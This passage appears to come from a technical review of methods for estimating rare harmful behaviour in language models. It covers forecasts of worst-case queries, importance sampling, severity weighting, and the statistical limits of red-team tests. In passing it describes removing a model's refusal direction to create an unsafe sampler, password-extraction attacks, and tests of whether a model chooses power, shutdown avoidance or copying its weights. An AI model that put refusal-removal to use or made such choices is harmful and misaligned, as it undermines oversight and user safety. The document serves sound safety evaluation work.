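- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once, $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$.

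Suppose two deployments each receive 100,000 queries. In the concentrated deployment, one query has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the rest have zero. In the even deployment, every query has an elicitation probability of 0.000005.

| Summary | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Mean elicitation probability | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 39% |
| Behaviour frequency above 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
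| Worst-query risk | 0.5 | 0.000005 |

In this example, aggregate risk adds little to the mean, which is the ordinary frequency-weighted failure rate. For any 100,000 queries with this mean, aggregate risk ranges from 39%, when the risk is spread evenly, to 50%, when it is all in one query. The worst-query risk differs between those two cases by a factor of 100,000.

In the concentrated deployment, a developer could remove all the risk by blocking one prompt, but until then anyone who learned the prompt would get a harmful answer half the time. In the even deployment, no prompt is worth blocking or sharing, since an attacker would need 200,000 attempts on average to get a harmful answer. The developer would have to change the model itself or screen its answers.

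Behaviour frequency measures how common the reliably dangerous prompts are. Aggregate risk is most useful when a single failure would be a catastrophe, whatever prompt caused it. For common failures, it soon approaches 100% and stops being informative.

Real failures can be concentrated in a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three fairly small models many variants of the same school mathematics problems. In each of three examples, one value of one quantity accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's errors. One model kept making mistakes when the fraction in a problem was 2/7. Sampling the troublesome values more often, and correcting for the extra sampling, reduced the number of model runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156. However, the researchers scored the majority vote of several answers, which removes one-off errors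 and makes failures look more concentrated than they are in single answers.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The forecast estimates $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability somewhere near $Q(100{,}000)$, but the worst query in a 1,000-query evaluation reaches only about $Q(1{,}000)$.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

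$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of one in a million gets a score of −2.6, 0.01 gets −1.5 and 0.5 gets 0.37. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so extending a line on this scale never gives a probability above 1.

Next, they look at the share of queries that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$. For the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores, this share is about $i/m$. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

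$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$. Converting this back into a probability gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore divides $-\log Q(n)$ by the same number. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 0.0001 and the tenth highest is 0.000001, and that the line passes through both points. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$.

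| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. It reaches a probability of 0.1 at about 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million is forecast to have an elicitation probability above 0.1. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing most elicitation probabilities from the measured values and the rare high ones from the line.

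The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high score $\psi$ is roughly $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$ for some constants $\mu$ and $\beta$, so its logarithm is a straight line in $\psi$. Taking the worst of more queries is a kind of optimisation, and Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family by analogy with language model training, where performance improves predictably with more optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but the line still has to be tested.

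### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues then used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

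They compared their line with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation, not just the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate test, described below.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
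|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecast errors were very uneven. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which sounds poor for a method meant to inform a release, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed.

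The log-normal fit did worst on behaviour frequency because a modest error in a probability can become a large error in a frequency. In the worked example, the forecast probability rises less than fourfold between 100,000 and a million queries. A forecaster who underestimated the probabilities by that factor would think the dangerous queries were about ten times rarer than they are.

The line's forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Whether it is good to lean towards overestimates depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often very small models produce a particular word, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's own method did better on two of three models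 when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

The scoring rule has an optional rarity premium $\gamma$ that controls how much rare events count in the average. For the same relative error, an event ten times rarer gets $10^{\gamma}$ times the weight. At $\gamma=0$, all events count about equally.

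In most of their tests on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, or a key word within it. This measure is quick to calculate without sampling, but it misses every other way of giving the same instructions. They also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases, though this figure leaves out false alarms.

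The test of misaligned choices used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which would increase its power, keep it from being shut down or copy its weights elsewhere. The very small errors for the worst prompt are less impressive because a probability that is already 0.3 can only slightly more than triple before it reaches 1. On questions where no prompt in the evaluation had reached 0.5, the forecasts' average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When Jones and colleagues averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

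The forecasts can also help testers choose where to look for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

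### Measuring one query's risk with fewer samples

Repeated sampling requires many samples when failures are rare. With 500 samples, a tester has only a 5% chance of seeing a failure whose probability is one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce the number needed. This method draws samples from a source where failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change of source.

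Their source is an unsafe version of the same model. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. This version gives harmful answers much more often. If it produces $k$ answers $x_i$ to a query $c$, the estimated elicitation probability for the original model is

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i),$$

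where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers get nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a suitable mixture, for example by letting the unsafe version write only the opening words and the original model finish.

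This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Its estimates were checked against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000.

Many seemingly safe queries had a small chance of a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase may come from false alarms, since the judge could wrongly flag any of the 10,000 answers to a request.

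Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such differences, but new samples confirmed the pattern. When Phi-4 answered each prompt 100 times, 5% of the original requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with 31% of the worst paraphrases.

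They then used the 7,725 paraphrases to test predictions for unseen queries, with 30% for evaluation and 70% as a simulated deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions matched the simulated deployment well, but this was a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The formula also does not extrapolate, because for any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the predicted chance is zero. And if the split was by individual paraphrase, as the description suggests, nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of one in the evaluation.

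Angell and colleagues suggest that the sampling method could still supply better elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' line. The method requires access to a model's weights, and they tested it only on small open models that answered single messages without reasoning first.

Outside testers without the weights can instead break a rare event into stages, a method described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). They keep the prompts that cause the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat until they reach the level they care about. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the event's probability is one in 10,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, though for those two models it measured only excessively long answers. Eshra and colleagues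 warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use, because a random procedure generates the prompts.

### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries was 0.017. It would have been 0.061 if the highest measured probability had been 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, and 0.003 if that probability had been 0.00003.

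Their tests also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, and the largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation. The models all date from 2024. The probability of a fixed sentence is harder to calculate for newer models that reason before answering, because it depends on the reasoning that comes first.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

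These factors probably overstate the problem for a careful user of the method, because they come from evaluations of only 44 prompts, where the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample. But larger evaluations didn't reliably improve the forecasts. In a related test on one of the models, with deployments ten times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Forecasts for some other measures, such as the length of answers, also tended to be too high.

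Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the highest scores. The second is that the true relationship may bend away from the line beyond the last measured point. The third, and the most worrying for safety, is a rare kind of query that the evaluation happens to miss.

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably miss it, but a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten such queries. A line fitted to the other queries would not account for the trick. The forecast is therefore least dependable where the worst query differs most from the rest, and the concentrated deployment in the earlier example is an extreme case.

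Changing the kind of queries has a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. When they drew the evaluation prompts from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from other types, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The root-mean-square error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst queries.

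The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password test, this training cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. It needed a rule that stopped it from raising any query's risk to fit the forecast line. An earlier version without the rule improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%.

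## Which weighting a safety claim needs

A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it fails less often than the previous model, or that it will never do anything catastrophic. A low average failure rate is good evidence for the first claim but very weak evidence for the second. The table lists five common safety claims, each with the score that fits it and a finding that would refute the claim.

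| Claim | Score that fits | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures have become rarer | Failure rates of both models, weighted by the same mix of traffic | Random samples, large enough to tell, in which the new model fails as often |
| No harm category is neglected | The score of the worst category | One category in which the model does badly |
| A persistent attacker will fail | Share of goals met within a stated number of attempts | One reproducible success within the stated limits |
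| Expected harm is below a limit | Frequency × failure rate × severity, added up over all kinds of request | Better estimates that put the total above the limit |
| No catastrophic act will occur in a year of use | Chance of at least one such act in all of that year's use | One such act |

Frequency weighting suits the claim that failures have become rarer, as long as both models are scored on the same mix of requests. Suppose specialist requests to the assistant in the earlier example fell from 9.99% of traffic to 4.99%, and everyday requests replaced them. The assistant's failure rate would fall from 0.196% to 0.151% even though the model hadn't changed.

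A safety claim that no category of harm is neglected needs the score of the worst category. A uniform average can hide a neglected category even though it counts every category equally, since a model could average 90% over ten categories while failing every test in one of them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the six best models all averaged more than 83% over ten kinds of harm, yet none of them responded safely most of the time in the category of privacy and impersonation.

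Even a worst-category score covers only the categories its benchmark includes. Yu and colleagues cite AIR 2024's comparison with three earlier safety benchmarks, the most comprehensive of which covered 71% of the detailed risk categories that AIR 2024 had drawn from regulations and company policies. A perfect worst-category score on that earlier benchmark would have given a regulator no information about the other 29%.

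The claim about catastrophe is the most demanding. Suppose a service answers a billion messages a day, and its developer will accept at most a 1% chance of a catastrophic act in a year. If messages fail independently, the failure rate can't be higher than about one in 36 trillion messages. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need to see no failures in roughly 100 trillion messages, or about 300 years of the service's traffic.

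### Expected harm

To compare many small failures with a few grave ones, an evaluator has to put a number on how bad each failure is. Let $f_i$ be the share of requests that are of kind $i$, $s_i$ the failure rate on them, and $h_i$ the harm that one failure does. The expected harm per request is

$$H = \sum_i f_i\, s_i\, h_i.$$

If every failure does one unit of harm, $H$ is the ordinary frequency-weighted failure rate. Suppose instead that a failure on the assistant's rare kind of request does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure. The totals for ten million requests are as follows.

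| Kind of request | Failures | Severity | Harm | Share of failures | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 46% | 1.5% |
| Specialist | 9,990 | 1 | 9,990 | 51% | 1.6% |
| Rare | 600 | 1,000 | 600,000 | 3% | 97% |

Removing the 600 rare failures improves a frequency-weighted score by the same amount as removing 600 everyday failures. With severity weighting, the first repair lowers expected harm by 97% and the second by 0.1%. Uniform weighting would also have drawn attention to the rare failures, but it would have done so even if the rare requests had been harmless questions about an obscure card game.

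Few safety benchmarks grade failures by severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard or earlier research. They recommend measuring risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do. As an illustration, they estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability at around $10,000, based on benchmark failure rates, how common each kind of request is, and the typical cost of such failures. That estimate could be much too low if a handful of failures cost millions.

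Other recent proposals include a severity grade in the score for each answer. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, uses

$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8},$$

where $H_q$ is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. $E$ and $N$, each from 1 to 4, grade how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A barely usable answer to the gravest kind of question scores 1.25, slightly more than the most dangerous possible answer to the mildest kind, which scores 1.

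On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst harm counts only five times as much as the mildest. If the assistant's rare failures had a severity of 5 instead of 1,000, they would make up 14% of the harm. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, uses a wider scale of 0 to 10, but it scores minor, reversible harm at 1 to 3 and lethal or catastrophic harm at 7 to 10. When an evaluator averages such scores, four minor harms can outweigh one catastrophe.

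Averages of this kind also leave out frequency. *MME-Safety* aims for a balanced spread of severities, and 30.8% of its samples are severe, which is surely far more than in ordinary use. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) states that its results don't estimate how common harm is in real traffic. Trained annotators wrote its prompts to cover four categories and four levels of severity. To calculate expected harm, an evaluator would still need to get the frequencies $f_i$ from another source.

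A bad answer may also do no harm, because the user ignores it or already knows better. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore has graders rate how likely a particular user is to be harmed, from 1 to 7, separately from how severe the harm would be. Advice to take on a large debt gets a 7 for likelihood if the user has no income. A tester who knew nothing about the user might give the same advice a much lower rating.

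OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates harm on four levels, from negligible to high, that combine severity and likelihood. It reports that models trained to give safe, partial answers make less severe mistakes than models trained mainly to refuse, which a plain failure rate could not have shown. But the descriptions of the levels overlap for extremely unlikely catastrophes, the failures that matter most here. Harm is negligible if its likelihood is extremely low and high if its worst-case severity is high, so such a catastrophe fits both levels.

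### When one guess decides the result

The severity of 1,000 in the assistant example was a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Severity of a rare failure | Rare kind's share of harm | Expected harm per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 76% | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 62 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 602 |

Once the guessed severity is large, expected harm rises almost in proportion to it, and the measured rates of other failures hardly affect the total. If the limit were 100 units of harm per 1,000 requests, the assistant would pass with a severity of 1,000 and fail with 10,000. Two experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on the severity of an event that has never happened.

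The guess about how much worse a rare failure is matters less to a developer who only has to decide what to fix. Removing the 600 rare failures prevents more harm than removing all 18,990 others if a rare failure is at least 32 times as bad as one of the others, so the developer can choose without knowing whether the true figure is 1,000 or 10,000.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to compare expected harm with a limit. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They acknowledge that most of the other inputs, including how much each kind of access restriction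 would help, are their own guesses.

For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that added harm would stay below $1 billion a year only if access restrictions cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. This implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year with public access. The permitted share would be about 7.5% if cybercrime cost $100 billion a year, and 0.75% if it cost $1 trillion. Public access would exceed the $1 billion limit throughout that range, so this conclusion is less sensitive to the assumed cost of cybercrime than the 1.5% figure is, though it still depends on the other guesses.

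The $1 billion limit comes from a California law about damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up the damage from a year of separate attacks. By their method, a thousand thefts of $1 million each would reach the limit even though none would be a catastrophe. Expected harm treats the thousand thefts and one $1 billion disaster as equal. Someone who thinks the disaster is worse, perhaps because a society recovers more easily from scattered losses, has to give it extra weight or set a separate limit for it.

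Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model completes every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figures. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. To keep a single lucky run from setting off the trigger, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds, so one lucky run would still be enough and the trigger amounts to worst-case aggregation over the runs.

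They found too little evidence to set any numerical limit for biological weapons, so expected harm is hardest to calculate for one of the dangers where severity matters most.

Some evaluators use a model to assign severity scores. *MME-Safety* has GPT-4o score two representative versions of each sample, then applies those scores to the other versions. This keeps the scores consistent, but it also copies any scoring mistake by GPT-4o to every version.

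McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, apply severity times likelihood to benchmarks themselves. They list 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision and 196 possible remedies, and use expert judgment to score how much each remedy helps. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune a model to it. The experts give this failure a severity of 0.8 out of 1 and estimate that limiting access reduces its likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24.

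Five of the researchers independently checked which of 196 remedies one benchmark had in place, and all five agreed on only 117. Whether a remedy is in place is mostly a question of fact, and guesses about severity probably vary more. All 26 benchmarks the researchers scored had significant risks in at least one area.

### The argument for scoring the worst case

Worst-case aggregation avoids guessing how often each kind of request occurs. The argument for using it with AI systems has four premises:

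- Someone will find the input on which the system does worst.
- A failure on that input would do so much harm that good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for it.
- Testers can find that input too, or one nearly as bad.
- Some systems do better than others on their worst inputs.

If all four premises hold, testers should judge a system by its worst input. The premise that someone will find that input is reasonable for a public chatbot, where one person can discover a jailbreak and post it for everyone else. It's weaker for accidents, because ordinary users aren't looking for the worst input and may never type it.

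The premise about harm holds for working instructions for a biological weapon but not for an insult. A model that can be tricked into one rude reply could still be a better choice than one that can't, if it gives far fewer dangerous answers. Anyone using worst-case aggregation therefore has to judge severity, at least to decide which failures to include.

Testers can find the worst unit if the units are ten languages or fourteen diseases. But they can't search every possible prompt, and an attacker may later find a worse one than any they tested.

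Systems are least likely to differ on their worst inputs when users can type anything. A user can supply most of a harmful text and ask the model to continue, translate or correct it. Some request of this kind will work on nearly any model, so nearly every model gets the same worst-case score of 100% failure.

A score based on the worst prompt can hide differences between models even in quite a small test. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models. Among the five models with listed rates, between 1.5% and 6.2% of responses were harmful. But 18 prompts made all seven models fail, so a score based on the worst prompt would be the same for all of them. With a sample of only 300 of the 6,000 prompts, there would be about a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful response even from the model with the 1.5% rate.

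A defender of worst-case aggregation can reply by limiting the threat model, the description of who is attacking and what they can do. Testers might consider only an attacker who has 100 attempts, no copy of the model's weights and no prior knowledge of the dangerous information. Some systems may then resist every attempt while others fail, so the score distinguishes between them again. But the resulting safety claim is narrower, since it doesn't cover an attacker with 101 attempts. A developer who chose the limits after seeing the results could also make almost any system pass.

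Another reply is to use a tail average. *SHARP* scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared their average risk with their average over the worst 5% of prompts. On the first version of its risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, ten of the 11 models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1. The tail average had the same problem as the worst case, because nearly every model did about as badly as possible on its worst prompts.

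*SHARP* therefore uses a logarithmic score, $L = -\log(1-H)$ apart from a tiny correction, which magnifies differences between values of $H$ near 1. The tail averages of those ten models then range from 3.5 to 8.4. But a prompt with an $H$ of 0.97 gets an $L$ of 3.5, and one with an $H$ of 0.9998 gets 8.5, so the comparison depends on fine distinctions made by AI judges. *SHARP* describes its scores as meaningful for ranking, which doesn't by itself justify averaging them.

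| Model | Mean risk | Mean over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.4 |

*SHARP*'s results give only modest support to its argument that averages hide large differences in the tail. Mean risk and tail risk put 54 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, and the exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both. The models also differ by a larger factor in mean risk (14) than in tail risk (five).

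The tail average is more useful as a cut-off. *SHARP* suggests rejecting any model whose tail risk exceeds a chosen tolerance, and treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as equivalent. With a tolerance of 4, five of the 11 models would pass, but evaluators would still have to justify choosing 4.

### How much a clean result proves

Many safety tests end without a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a rate $p$, which would be too high, or at half that rate, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the chance of $n$ harmless answers at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one:

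$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is too dangerous by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. A regulator who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was too dangerous should still think the chance is about 44%.

At a rate of 1%, a much smaller test is informative. Only 138 harmless answers are enough to halve the odds, which would reduce the regulator's suspicion from 50% to 33%. To reach a target ratio $\tau$, a tester needs approximately

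$$n \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\tau)}{p}$$

prompts, so a failure that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times as large.

| What a clean result should achieve | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Catch a model with this rate 95% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
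| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can afford to run, a test that finds no failures can't even halve the odds that a model has a failure rarer than about one in 72,000 prompts. This limit is of the same order as the detection floor for replayed chat traffic. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such failures and rely on other evidence.

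The ratio of 0.77 is partly due to Kaur's choice of hypotheses, because a model that fails at half the rate is hard to distinguish from one that fails at the full rate. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59 at a rate of 0.1%, which is stronger but still weak evidence.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test in which exactly one answer is harmful, and finds that at a rate of 1% the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate, because with 520 prompts a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. At a rate of 0.1%, a tester would expect at most one failure in two such tests, so a single failure points towards danger and outweighs a clean result.

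### Eight test suites compared with the bound

Kaur then checks whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to catch rare failures. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of catching a model that fails 1% of the time. None has the 2,995 needed for a model that fails 0.1% of the time, although the largest would miss such a model only 12% of the time. The same model would pass every prompt in AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

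Showing that failures have become rarer requires much larger tests because it involves comparing two models. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The largest suite in the audit, a version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions, would detect that fall 59% of the time, and HarmBench would detect it 19% of the time. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% but too small to show that the rate is lower than the previous model's.

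This audit compares the suites' sizes and doesn't rank their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, guided by published estimates, and applied the same rates to every suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but under any reasonable change to them, these tests would still be far too small to detect failure rates around 0.01%.

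All these numbers assume that the prompts are approximately independent. Benchmark makers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. As Kaur warns, this is a rough correction, but clustering always makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

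Developers seldom publish enough data to make the correction. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be from four to 20. Users receive responses, so most would want to know the rate per response.

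The prompts must also resemble the requests that the claim is about. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers type, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Finding no failures on one mix of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

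For the claim that a persistent attacker will fail, Kaur suggests counting whole attack campaigns instead of prompts, because an expert who adapts each attempt to the last answer isn't producing independent results. Suppose a team's campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaigns succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failures in a row would divide the odds by less than eight.

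These percentages are only illustrations. To measure the real ones, developers would have to run the same campaigns on models they already know to be dangerous or acceptable. A published attack success rate doesn't include that comparison.

Severity enters Kaur's calculation through the target ratio. If releasing a dangerous model costs $L$ times as much as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds of danger before the test are $O$, the developer should require

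$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

With even odds and $L=100$, the target is 0.01, and reaching it takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%. Raising $L$ to 1,000 adds only about 460 more, so a wrong guess about severity matters much less here than in a calculation of expected harm, where a tenfold error can change the result almost tenfold. The main obstacle is still the failure rate, because a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

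### How aviation treats grave failures

Aircraft designers also face failures too rare to test for. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets safety rules for aircraft. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to one accepted way of meeting those rules, allows a lower probability of failure for each step up in severity.

| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
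|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA's probability limit falls by a factor of 100 at each step in severity. If the limits were meant to keep probability times severity constant, a catastrophic failure would count a million times as much as a minor one. The FAA doesn't present its limits as severity weights, and they may partly reflect extra caution about disasters. Even so, that ratio is far larger than in AI benchmarks that give the worst harm five or ten times the weight of the mildest.

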